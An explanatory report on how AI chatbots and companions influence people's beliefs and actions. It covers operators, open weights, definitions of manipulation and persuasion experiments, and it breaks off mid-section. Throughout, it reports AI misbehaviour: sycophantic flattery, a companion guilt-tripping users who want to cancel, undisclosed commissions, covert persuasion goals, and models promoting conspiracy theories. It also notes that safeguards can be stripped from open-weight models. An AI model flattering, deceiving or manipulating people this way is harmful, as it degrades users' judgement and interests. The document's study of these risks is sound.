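# Influence by AI Companions and Chatbots When No One Answers for It

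## Chatbots, companions and the people who run them

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. An AI companion is a chatbot with a lasting character, often a friend or romantic partner, and an ongoing relationship with its user. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Gausen defines influence as an AI system convincing someone to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have. The definition covers a chatbot that talks a smoker into quitting as well as one that talks a pensioner into a bad investment. One worry is that some of this influence comes from people whom nobody can hold to account. Judging that worry requires a rough understanding of how chatbots work and who runs them.

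### How a chatbot produces a reply

Almost every current chatbot runs on a large language model. The model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a procedure for calculating with them. Given some text, the model calculates a probability for every word fragment that could come next. Software picks one of the likelier fragments, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, building the reply one fragment at a time. The developer, the organisation that trains the model, sets the weights by having the model predict each successive fragment of an enormous body of writing and adjusting the weights slightly after each batch of errors.

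A model fresh from that process can continue a text but is poor at conversation. Given a question, it may well produce more questions instead of an answer. Post-training turns it into a chatbot. The developer trains it further on sample conversations, then collects ratings of its replies and adjusts the weights to make the kinds of reply people rate highly more probable. Much of a chatbot's manner comes from this stage, including how warm it is, what it refuses, and how sycophantic it is, meaning how much it tends to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its replies less accurate.

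In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 for relationship-seeking, which means presenting the chatbot as a personality and trying to build a bond with the user. The scores, which another model assigned, rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Raters usually judge single exchanges, which the researchers suggest favours immediate appeal and may explain why current models are so sociable. This explanation is plausible, but it is conjecture.

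The operator, the person or firm that offers the chatbot to users, can steer it further without changing its weights. The operator writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation and normally hidden from the user. It might give the chatbot a name and a temperament, or tell it to steer the conversation toward a paid subscription. The model receives the system prompt, the earlier messages and the newest message as one long text, and each new piece of its reply depends on all of that text, so a persistent user can sometimes override the operator's instructions. Changes inside the model are harder to override. Kirk and colleagues wanted to set a level of friendliness that participants could not cancel with their own instructions, so they altered the model's internal calculations instead of relying on a prompt.

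They could do so because they used Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and customers can only send text and get text back. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reserves "open-source" for models whose code and training process are also public, but the weights are what matter for influence. Anyone with a copy of them can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small specialised collection of text, to give it new habits or remove its refusals. The Institute says that removing safeguards is quick and cheap, and hard for the developer to prevent. It also lists benefits of openness, including independent scrutiny of the kind Kirk and colleagues carried out. Once a copy is on someone else's machine, the developer cannot recall it or see its conversations.

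### What makes a companion

*Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) describes three layers that an operator adds to a language model to make a companion: a description of the character, a store of memories, and cues that make the exchange feel human. A language model on its own retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so the operator's software keeps notes in a database, such as the name of the user's sister or the day of a job interview, and pastes the relevant ones into the text that the model receives. The user feels remembered, but the software is only looking up notes, and the operator decides which notes are stored and retrieved.

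Court documents filed in Texas in December 2024 list the human-like cues at Character.AI, one of the largest companion services. They include typing indicators, an occasional "um", and pauses as long as a person would need to write a message. Rijo remarks that none of these cues improves the answer. New York's statute on companions defines them by similar features: they retain information across sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters.

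General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are made for tasks, and a conversation with one can end when the task does. But many assistants now have memories too, and a user who confides in one every evening is using it as a companion. *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026), a report from a Stanford workshop that Anthropic helped to organise, calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category". Counting only the apps advertised as companions will therefore miss most companionship use.

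### The chain behind one app

Suppose a woman types a message to Mara, a character in a companion app on her phone. The app sends her message to the operator's server. The server adds the system prompt, the description of Mara, some stored notes and the last few dozen messages, then sends everything to a hosting service, whose computers run the model. The reply comes back along the same path a second or two later.

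A developer trained the model and published its weights. A hobbyist fine-tuned it to refuse fewer requests, and another user of the app wrote the character Mara. An app store lists the product, and a payment firm collects the monthly fee.

| Actor | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | With a closed model on its own servers, the text that passes through. With downloaded open weights, nothing. | A closed model at any time, including cutting a customer off. With open weights, only the next release. |
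| People who alter the weights | The weights and their own training material, but no users' conversations. | The model's habits, tone and refusals. |
| Hosting service | In principle, all text that its machines process. In practice, whatever its contracts and logging allow. | Whether the model runs at all. Some services also filter content. |
| Operator | The system prompt, the conversations, the stored memories, and who pays. | All of these, plus the choice of model, often without the user noticing. |
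| Author of the character | The character's description, and usually nobody else's chats. | Personality, backstory and opening lines. |
| App store or payment firm | The listing, the declared age rating, complaints and transactions. | Whether the app can reach customers or take their money, but not a word of any reply. |
| User | Her own messages and the replies. | What she writes, a few settings, and whether she stays. |

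The operator can see and change the most, while the user can see and change little. She normally doesn't know what instructions Mara has been given or which model is running. The well-known companies involved, the app store and perhaps the developer, may know little more. App stores in particular rely on what operators declare. Rijo reports that Deepsee.io, a firm that checks advertising quality, counted 306 companion apps on both major stores. Google Play rated 106 of them as open to minors, while Apple's App Store rated the same 106 as 17 and over.

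One person or company can hold several of these roles. Meta trains models, runs them and offers them to the public. Character.AI operates its service, but its users write the characters and had created more than 18 million by May 2026. An individual can be operator, author and fine-tuner at once, and rent everything else.

### How many people use them

Chatbot use is now common. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of US adults polled in May 2026 had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. The Pew Research Center found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). Both sets of polls show steep growth, but the weekly rate in one exceeds the overall rate in the other, which suggests that the results depend heavily on wording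 and sampling.

The most informative survey on companionship comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which questioned a census-representative sample of 2,028 adults before a four-week trial of AI companionship. Over the previous year, 33% had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Kirk and colleagues report that 68% used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT and 5% used purpose-built companions. The institute explains that these two shares cover only people who reported some companionship use, and that respondents could pick several products. Less than 2% of all the adults surveyed had therefore used a purpose-built companion for this.

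Other surveys show a similar pattern. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026), based on a survey of 2,000 adults in December 2025, found that 31% of regular users turn to language models for personal and emotional support, while only a small minority use companion apps. In the United States, Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found that 27% of adult internet users have significant emotional or social interactions with general chatbots. A third of that group, or about 9% of adult internet users, consider the bot a friend.

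*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. It found that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. In most countries, people most often rated that companionship as middling. The British figure is also 33%, but this is a coincidence, because the British question covered any emotional support over a whole year.

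Purpose-built companions still reach a great many people. Character.AI alone had over 20 million monthly users in spring 2026. Large companies have also begun to offer assistants that start conversations. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes Muse, which launched in September, as a personal agent (a program that acts on the user's behalf) that "proactively helps people meet their goals". More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). The number of accounts overstates use. Internal data from some weeks after the launch, described in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, showed that a little over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week.

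None of these numbers measures influence. The closest is Rainie and Anderson's finding that 22% of US users have felt manipulated by a chatbot. That is a poor measure. It could be too low because users may not notice skilful manipulation, or too high because an irritated user may call a clumsy sales pitch manipulation.

### Where the worry came from

*Risks from AI persuasion*, a forum post from before ChatGPT, is an early statement of the worry. Political canvassing and advertising seem to change people's views very little, and only about 5% of Americans changed the party they leaned towards between 2011 and 2017. Yet friends and partners probably shape people's views a good deal. The post attributes the difference to how much personalised time they can give. No campaign can afford to give every voter an attentive companion for months, but AI could remove that limit.

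The post describes two ways chatbots might come to influence people's opinions. In the first, a person bonds with a companion bot, which comes to affect their opinions about as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would, except that someone else controls the bot's opinions. In the second, an assistant bot proves reliable on everyday matters that the person can check, so they come to trust it on matters they cannot check and let it filter their news. Harm can occur even if nobody intends it, because a developer who trains a system on customers' approval will tend to get one that tells people what they want to hear.

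The author had many doubts. They thought that evolution should have made people hard for untrusted parties to manipulate and that earlier alarms about social media looked overblown, so a similar new alarm needed better evidence than usual. They gave each scenario a 30% chance of becoming feasible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long horizons, but called such numbers "very made-up".

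It also had rich actors in mind, mainly governments and the advertising industry. One of its sums imagines spending $100 million on paid conversations, which at $20 an hour buys 30 million ten-minute chats to train on. Open weights change that part of the picture, since a small operator can start from a model that someone else paid to train. The worry in its newer form comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

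1. Conversation with a chatbot changes what people believe and do.
2. It does so in ordinary daily use as well as in experiments.
3. Small operators can bring about such changes, using open-weight models and little money.
4. Nobody can make those operators answer for it, in the sense of explaining their conduct to someone able to judge it and impose consequences.

Conclusion: in daily life, people are open to influence for which no one answers.

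Even if every premise is true, the conclusion may be weak, because the premises may concern different chatbots. Most of the emotional use in the surveys involves general assistants run by a handful of large companies with known addresses, so evidence about their users supports the second premise but not the fourth. The conclusion holds only if small operators have their own users, who stay long enough to be influenced. Survey evidence for this is weak, since under 2% of British adults had tried a purpose-built companion, and that group presumably includes customers of big services such as Character.AI. Still, the influence would matter, at least to the people affected, even if only a few thousand talked every night to a character whose instructions they could not see.

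## Persuasion, manipulation and deception told apart

Whether a chatbot's influence is worrying depends partly on how the influence works. A smoker might quit because a chatbot explained what smoking does to his lungs, or because it told him, falsely, that his daughter had begged it for help. He quits either way, but most people would object to the lie. Philosophers have long argued about where acceptable influence ends, and AI researchers have borrowed their definitions. They have had to adapt them because a chatbot can influence people in ways that nobody planned.

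### The terms

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) explain the main terms with the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work later. She might argue that shoppers stay out late in summer, so late shifts would earn the team more commission, or she might offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion, since the staff can weigh what she says and refuse. If she threatens to sack anyone who goes home, and they cannot afford to lose their jobs, she is coercing them. If she makes the threat but has no power to sack anyone, she is deceiving them, because she has changed their beliefs about their options without changing the options.

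Influence includes persuasion, coercion, deception and manipulation. Persuasion changes a belief or action by giving reasons or appeals that the person can weigh. Coercion removes every acceptable alternative. It leaves the person's judgement intact and relies on it, because someone who did not understand a threat would have no reason to comply. Deception causes a false belief. Manipulation changes a belief or action by means that bypass or exploit the person's judgement, and the disagreement is mostly about which means do so.

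El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use "persuasion" as a broad term that covers both rational persuasion and manipulation, while Susser and colleagues use it only for the respectful kind. The narrow sense is clearer, but many experiments use the broad one, so a finding that a chatbot "persuaded" people often means only that they changed their minds, by whatever means.

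*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) says that most definitions of deception require the deceiver to intend to create a belief that he himself thinks false. He can do this with true statements. For example, he might mention some recent crashes to keep someone off a plane. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) drops the requirement of intent, so that a chatbot deceives whenever it influences someone by inducing a false belief. The paper acknowledges that this is broader than the ordinary meaning. A chatbot that makes up a court case deceives its user only in this broader sense.

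### Four tests for manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) begins with an example in which Irving has run out of good reasons to give his friend Tonya. It lists ten things he might try next, including charm, guilt trips, nagging, and making her doubt her own judgement. People call all of these manipulation, but a shared feature is hard to find.

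One candidate for what makes influence manipulative is hidden intent. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as deliberate influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. In one of their examples, you love martinis but ought not to drink, and your friends parade martinis in front of you. You know what they are doing, so whatever you do is your own decision. In another, friends who want you to drink less post articles about calories where they know you will see them. The articles are accurate and you agree that you should cut down, but your friends have still manipulated you because they influenced you through a plan you could not see.

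Nagging and guilt trips are a problem for this view because the target usually knows what is going on. Susser and colleagues reply that such a person either cannot resist, and has been coerced, or can resist and has given in to bad reasons. This reply saves the definition, but it puts open emotional blackmail, when the target can resist it, in the same class as a bad argument.

On a second approach, influence is manipulative if it bypasses reasoning. Subliminal advertising would do this if it worked as people imagine, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that none of Irving's ten tactics bypasses Tonya's reasoning so completely. A looser version, which counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, is too broad because it includes gruesome pictures on cigarette packets and wearing a good suit to an interview. Several philosophers have therefore taken the intermediate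 view that manipulation makes a person's deliberation worse, or leads her away from the reasons that apply to her, while she continues to deliberate.

Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that manipulation works by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness of the target. The weakness might be a bias in reasoning, a bad conscience or a fear of being alone. The great advantage of this test is that it covers both tricks and pressure. But it does not explain what the two have in common. It also needs some way to tell a weakness from an ordinary attachment, since a mother who gets her son to visit by saying she misses him is not obviously manipulating him.

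The last test is harm to the person's interests. Anne Barnhill includes it in her definition of manipulation, which is influence that makes someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of an ideal in ways that typically do not serve that person's self-interest. Few philosophers would rely on harm alone, because people can manipulate someone for that person's own good, as the calorie articles show. Carroll and colleagues add that harm has to be measured against a baseline, since people's views change anyway. Deciding which changes have left someone worse off is often a political judgement.

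### Five chatbots

The disagreements are easier to see in cases. Imagine five chatbots:

- **The advocate.** A woman asks about a proposed rent law, and the chatbot gives her eight facts. All are true and all count against the law.
- **The debunker.** A man believes that the moon landings were faked. The chatbot answers his evidence point by point until he gives up the belief.
- **The lonely companion.** Mara, the companion character, tells a user who is about to cancel that she will be lonely without her.
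- **The paid adviser.** A chatbot recommends an investment fund and does not mention that the fund's seller pays its operator a commission.
- **The flatterer.** A model praises a weak business plan because people rating its replies in training preferred praise. Nobody wanted it to flatter.

| Chatbot | Hidden intent | Bypassed reasoning | Exploited weakness | Harm to interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
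| Advocate | Yes, if someone told it to take a side and the user thinks it neutral | No on the strict reading; yes if worse deliberation is enough | Perhaps: people seldom ask what is missing | Depends on what she does next |
| Debunker | Only if it conceals its purpose | No | No | No |
| Lonely companion | No, if the plea and its purpose are plain | Partly: guilt does much of the work | Yes: attachment and guilt | Depends on whether staying is good for her |
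| Paid adviser | Yes | No on the strict reading; yes if worse deliberation is enough | Yes: her trust, and her ignorance of the commission | Only if the fund suits her badly |
| Flatterer | No | Partly: praise takes the place of reasons | Yes in effect, though nobody aimed at it | Likely, if she invests in the plan |

Only the debunker comes close to passing every test, and even it can fail the hidden-intent test. Suppose a charity runs it as a friendly chatbot about space and never mentions that its aim is to change minds. The man ends up with a true belief for good reasons, but by the reasoning in the martini example, the charity has manipulated him.

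Whether the advocate manipulates users depends on what they assume about it. A lawyer in court also presents one side, but she doesn't mislead the judge, who knows whom she represents. Susser and colleagues use this kind of assumption to answer the objection that nobody can know everything that influences them. A smoker who sees a health warning can guess roughly who put it there and why. If the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print the warnings so that smokers would take up drinking, that guess would be wrong, and the influence would be hidden in the sense relevant to manipulation. By the same reasoning, the advocate is unobjectionable if it is labeled something like "campaign assistant", but manipulative if it looks like a neutral source.

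Such a label would help Mara's user less. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) collects reports from people who feel guilt and shame about "abandoning" a companion, sometimes after the companion described itself as hurt or afraid. One user of the companion app Replika wrote that the companion was "a program", and in the same post worried about her being left alone. This user knew the companion was software and was attached to it anyway. A theory that counts only hidden influence as manipulation will tend to miss this. The plea might still be deceptive, because it suggests a feeling that, on El-Sayed and colleagues' view, no AI system can have.

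Hidden intent and harm conflict most sharply in the case of the paid adviser. If the fund happens to be the best one for the customer, she has lost nothing, but she would reasonably feel cheated if she learned about the adviser's commission.

One response to these difficulties is to give up on a strict definition. Shlomo Cohen, whom the encyclopedia discusses, thinks that cases resemble typical examples of manipulation to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary. Barnhill has suggested that for many practical purposes it is enough to identify what people object to in an influence and ask whether it is a problem. This suits chatbots well, because a complaint such as "the seller pays the operator, and the customer does not know" points to a remedy in a way that "the adviser is manipulative" does not.

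If a single definition is needed, the most practical one combines bypassed reasoning with exploited weakness and treats intent and harm as separate questions. El-Sayed and colleagues take roughly this approach. They define a manipulative output as one likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. An investigator can apply that definition to a transcript without having to establish intent. It covers Mara's plea, the paid adviser and probably the flatterer. The advocate remains a borderline case, which seems right.

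### Whose intention?

Susser and colleagues think that manipulation requires intention. They argue that people accept that unseen causes shape their choices, but do not expect somebody to be meddling. On this view, the flatterer manipulates nobody because it has no such intention. That is hard to accept, since a salesman who used the same words on purpose, with the same effect, would clearly be manipulating people.

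Even human manipulators do not always have a plan. The encyclopedia retells Kate Manne's story of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. She seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, though she does not consciously intend to. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about the means.

It is unclear whether a chatbot has aims at all, so Carroll and colleagues separate incentives from intent. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward in training. To find incentives, they draw a causal diagram and look for a path from the system's action, through a person's state of mind, to the reward. A chatbot that flatters has such a path, because praise pleases the rater, who then gives a high score. An incentive does not guarantee the behaviour, because the system may never discover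 it in training. A model can also pick up manipulative habits without an incentive, by imitating the novels and web pages in its training text.

For Carroll and colleagues, intent requires that the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They say this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind or moral status. One sign of intent would be a change of tactics that preserves the system's influence over a person. If the flatterer met a user who disliked praise and tried to win him over by confiding in him instead, its behaviour would look planned, whereas continuing to praise him would look more like a habit. Carroll and colleagues found no agreed way to measure intent, and they insist that designers remain responsible for safety whether or not a system has it.

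*Online Manipulation* was about advertisers and platforms, whose owners have purposes. Theories of manipulation developed for such cases fit generative AI less well. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) finds that an account of manipulation as intentional trickery covers a swindler who uses a chatbot as a tool, but that it offers no ready way to classify manipulation that emerges from the system without anyone intending it. The paper suggests that this unintended kind may be the greater threat.

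The encyclopedia describes several solutions. One could drop the requirement of intention, keep it and deny that the flatterer manipulates, or say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk's option is more interesting. He defines manipulation by carelessness, meaning that the influencer disregards whether his method gives the other person reasons to do, think or feel as he wishes. On a related view, the fault lies with a designer who took too little care to prevent manipulative behaviour.

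Carelessness is a promising standard when several people have helped make a chatbot. Suppose that Mara's author made her needy because needy characters are more fun to write, the developer trained the model on ratings that favoured warmth, and the operator chose it because subscribers stayed longer. None of them planned to make anyone feel guilty about cancelling, so looking for someone who intended it would fail. But each could have thought about how Mara would treat a user who wanted to leave, and the operator could most easily have found out, since it can read the conversations and rewrite the system prompt. If the operator finds Mara pleading with users to stay and leaves the pleas in because they keep people paying, it is no longer merely careless. It is hard to say how much care is enough, particularly for a hobbyist who runs an app alone and has never read most of its chats.

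### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm, the damage that manipulation does to someone's autonomy or reasoning, from outcome harm, the damage that follows from the changed belief or action. Either can occur without the other. A chatbot might give sound reasons for a healthier diet to someone who then develops an eating disorder, which is an outcome harm with no process harm. The paid adviser who happens to recommend the best fund causes process harm but no outcome harm.

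Many philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong pro tanto, meaning that it always counts against an action but other considerations can outweigh it. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. He may well have done the right thing, but an honest way of doing it would have been better. Cohen, however, thinks that manipulation is not even typically bad, because so much of it harmlessly smooths social life. Sophie Gibert argues that it is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. If either is correct, calling Mara's plea manipulation is not enough to condemn it, and a critic also has to say what it damaged or which right it infringed.

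Process harm is easier to look for before a chatbot reaches the public, because it shows in the text, while the outcome depends on the user's life. Susser and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, an attempt is manipulation only if it succeeds, and that outsiders often cannot establish whether it did. They therefore also use the term "manipulative practices" for strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. European law puts more weight on outcomes and bans such practices only where they cause significant harm or are likely to.

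Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tried to measure both sides. They ran nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, finance and health. Two of the three groups talked to the model, which had a covert goal such as winning them over to a policy. The researchers told it to use specific manipulative cues with one of these groups, and not to deceive or invent misinformation with the other. The third group read cards that favoured one side.

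A second AI model then searched the policy conversations for eight cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the first model had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal. Yet on policy questions the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or got them to act. In finance and health, the manipulative version was more effective on some measures. Counting cues doesn't reliably predict whether an attempt will work, though the cues may still be objectionable in themselves.

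The figure of 8.8% also depends heavily on the definition of manipulation. Of the five invented chatbots, only Mara would clearly match a cue on this list, because she appeals to guilt. The list has no entry for flattery, one-sided facts or silence about a commission. On the hidden-intent test, by contrast, almost every conversation in both groups was at least an attempt at manipulation, because the model was always working towards a goal it had not disclosed.

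## How far one conversation moves opinions and actions

People are poor judges of how much a conversation has changed their minds. They may misremember what they thought before, or credit the chatbot with a change that would have happened anyway. Researchers therefore run experiments, and tens of thousands of people have now taken part in those on chatbots.

### Measuring a persuasive effect

Suppose researchers want to know how much the advocate, the chatbot that argues against a rent law, changes people's support for the law. They ask 200 people to rate their support from 0 to 100, then randomly assign each person to one of two groups. One group talks to the advocate, and the control group talks to the same model about recycling. Everyone then rates the law again. Because the assignment is random, the groups should differ only by chance in age, politics or stubbornness. The researchers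 include the control conversation because ten minutes with a chatbot, or answering the same question twice, might shift ratings by itself.

Say both groups start with an average of 50. Afterwards the advocate's group averages 42 and the control group 49. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two changes:

(42 − 50) − (49 − 50) = −7 points

If the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely people's answers vary, is 28 points, a 7-point effect is 7/28, or 0.25 SD. Dividing by the SD lets researchers compare the effect with results from a 1-to-7 scale. But with only 100 people in each group, the margin of error is nearly 8 points, so the advocate may have had no effect. With 1,000 in each group, the margin shrinks to about 2.5 points, which is why the better experiments are so large.

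A "point" can also mean different things. Here it is a step on a rating scale, but in many experiments it is a percentage point in the share of people who support a law or would vote for a candidate. A small shift in ratings can create many new supporters if a lot of people start near the middle of the scale, while a large shift among firm opponents may create none.

### Votes and policies

Election campaigns are a difficult setting for a chatbot to persuade people because most voters have already heard plenty about the candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people in the United States, Canada and Poland talk to a chatbot that favoured one of two leading candidates. The American participants first named the policy or personal quality that mattered most to them, and the researchers added their answers to the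 chatbot's instructions. The researchers told participants that the AI was neutral, and revealed its purpose only afterwards. These conversations were therefore attempts at manipulation under the hidden-intent test, although the chatbot was instructed to stay respectful and factual.

Among the more than 2,300 people in the American experiment, support for the candidate the chatbot argued for rose by around 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, Vargiu and Nai report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). In the published reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a journal referee objected that a move from 100 to 98 means little when the person remains firmly on the same side.

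The answers on voting address part of this objection. Lin and colleagues asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. Harris's share was 3.1 percentage points higher among people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot than among those who had talked to the pro-Trump one. The corresponding gap for Trump was 2.2 points. Among 1,530 people in Canada, the gaps were 8.4 points for Carney and 9.8 for Poilievre. Among 2,118 people in Poland, they were 9.5 points for Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Nawrocki.

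These gaps are larger than the effect of a single chatbot, because each combines a push towards a candidate with a push away. Comparing each group's answers before and after the conversation shows shifts of 2.1 points towards Harris, 1.4 towards Trump and 5.0 towards Carney. The American figures may be lower because almost everyone had a settled view of Trump. A smaller experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, which most voters think about far less, found shifts of more than 10 points on the 100-point scale.

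Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. That suggests chatbots are more persuasive, but comparing studies with different people and methods is risky. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested both in the same experiment. Some participants watched a 30- to 60-second advertisement arguing that immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge residents. Others discussed the proposal with one of four chatbots, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The advertisement increased the share of people supporting the proposal by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots by 20.3 on average.

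Both figures look much larger than Lin and colleagues' results, partly because Chen and colleagues counted anyone who moved from indifference to mild agreement as a new supporter, and asked immediately after the conversation or video. The comparison between conversation and video was also uneven in length, since a typical conversation included about 600 words from the chatbot and took far longer to read than the video took to watch.

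An earlier paper by the same three researchers and three colleagues, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), had tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model from Anthropic, and found no advantage over such advertisements. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to better models. Their two experiments tested seven models on 19,145 people. In the later one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted support by 18.7 points, OpenAI's GPT-5 by 15.6, Google's Gemini 3 by 14.7 and xAI's Grok 4 by 11.8. The gap between Claude and Grok is fairly secure, at least on the minimum wage, where the estimates were most precise, but the order of the models between them is uncertain. All seven models are now more than a year old, so the ranking matters less than the fact that only one chatbot in the thousands of conversations declined to argue its side.

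A short video may be weak competition for a chatbot, however. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with people who had strong reasons to win. In three of its four experiments, 4,055 people chatted by text about British policies without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI. Compared with a control conversation on a non-political subject, ordinary people recruited online moved opinion by 4.7 points on a 100-point scale. Professional canvassers moved it by 6.9 points, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and stood to win up to £1,000. The chatbots moved opinion by about 13 points, and none of the human persuaders the researchers assessed individually did reliably better than the AI average.

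### Conspiracy theories and moral judgements

Policy opinions may be easy to move because many people hold them loosely, but a chatbot has also weakened belief in conspiracy theories, which have a reputation for being much harder to shift. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 believers to describe a theory they held and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and belief in unrelated conspiracy theories fell too. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*. The researchers have since posted a "correction archive" of the study's data, so the exact figures call for a little caution.

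People gave up false beliefs when their actual reasons were answered, but this leaves open whether it mattered that the answers were true. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite case in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, first released in January. They recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and randomly assigned them a chatbot that argued for or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard GPT-4o, with its safeguards intact, was about as persuasive as the modified version in both directions.

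The rise of 13.6 points equals 1.19 SD. That figure is large because the researchers had picked people who were uncertain, so the first ratings had an SD of only about 11 points. In a group with an SD of 30, the same rise would be less than half an SD. The experiment had no control group, since earlier work had found almost no change after an unrelated chat. This weakness is smaller than it seems, because thinking about the theory for a few minutes could hardly have raised belief in one group and lowered it in the other.

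Debunking the theory still had some advantages over promoting it. When the chatbot argued against the theory, 16% of people moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points and left the debunking effect about the same. Part of that reduction came from conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory at all. In the rest, it could still mislead people by choosing true facts and leaving out their context.

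Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other side, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build in resistance to such instructions, but most developers whose models were tested had not.

After the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Belief fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. This shows that the new beliefs were not yet entrenched, but it is weak evidence about ordinary use, where nobody tells people that a chatbot has misled them or corrects what it said.

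Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether a chatbot could change moral judgements. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly, on a nine-point scale. After rating each of four acts, participants spent five minutes discussing it with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their rating. After rating each of the other four, they chatted about harmless subjects such as cats and dogs. Where the chatbot pushed for stricter judgement, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Where it pushed for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and was 7.0 two weeks later.

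The paper describes the effect as strengthening over those two weeks, but its own test found no significant difference between ratings given just after the chat and those given at follow-up. The sample is also very small, with only 47 people returning. The result for stricter judgement at follow-up is based on 26 of them, because many participants had given no low ratings for the chatbot to raise.

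A larger problem is that the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up. Extreme answers tend to drift towards the middle anyway when people answer again (regression to the mean), and by the follow-up, ratings above 5 had fallen even for acts that participants had never discussed. The ratings of undiscussed acts had hardly moved immediately after the chats, so the immediate shift is more credible. But the control conversations were not about the acts, and thinking about a nepotistic manager for five minutes might soften a harsh judgement without any persuasion. The study makes it plausible that chatbots can change moral judgements of particular acts, but its title refers to lasting changes in moral values, which is much more than 53 people and eight short scenarios can support.

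### Signatures and money

Changing a rating takes no effort, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would also act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports their two experiments with 14,779 adults in Britain. The chatbot's task was to get people to sign a real petition, on a subject such as facial recognition, child poverty or the treatment of pigs, without revealing this aim. A control group chatted about something neutral. Anyone willing to sign then had to go to a separate page, enter a name and email address, accept emails from the organisation behind the petition and press the button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

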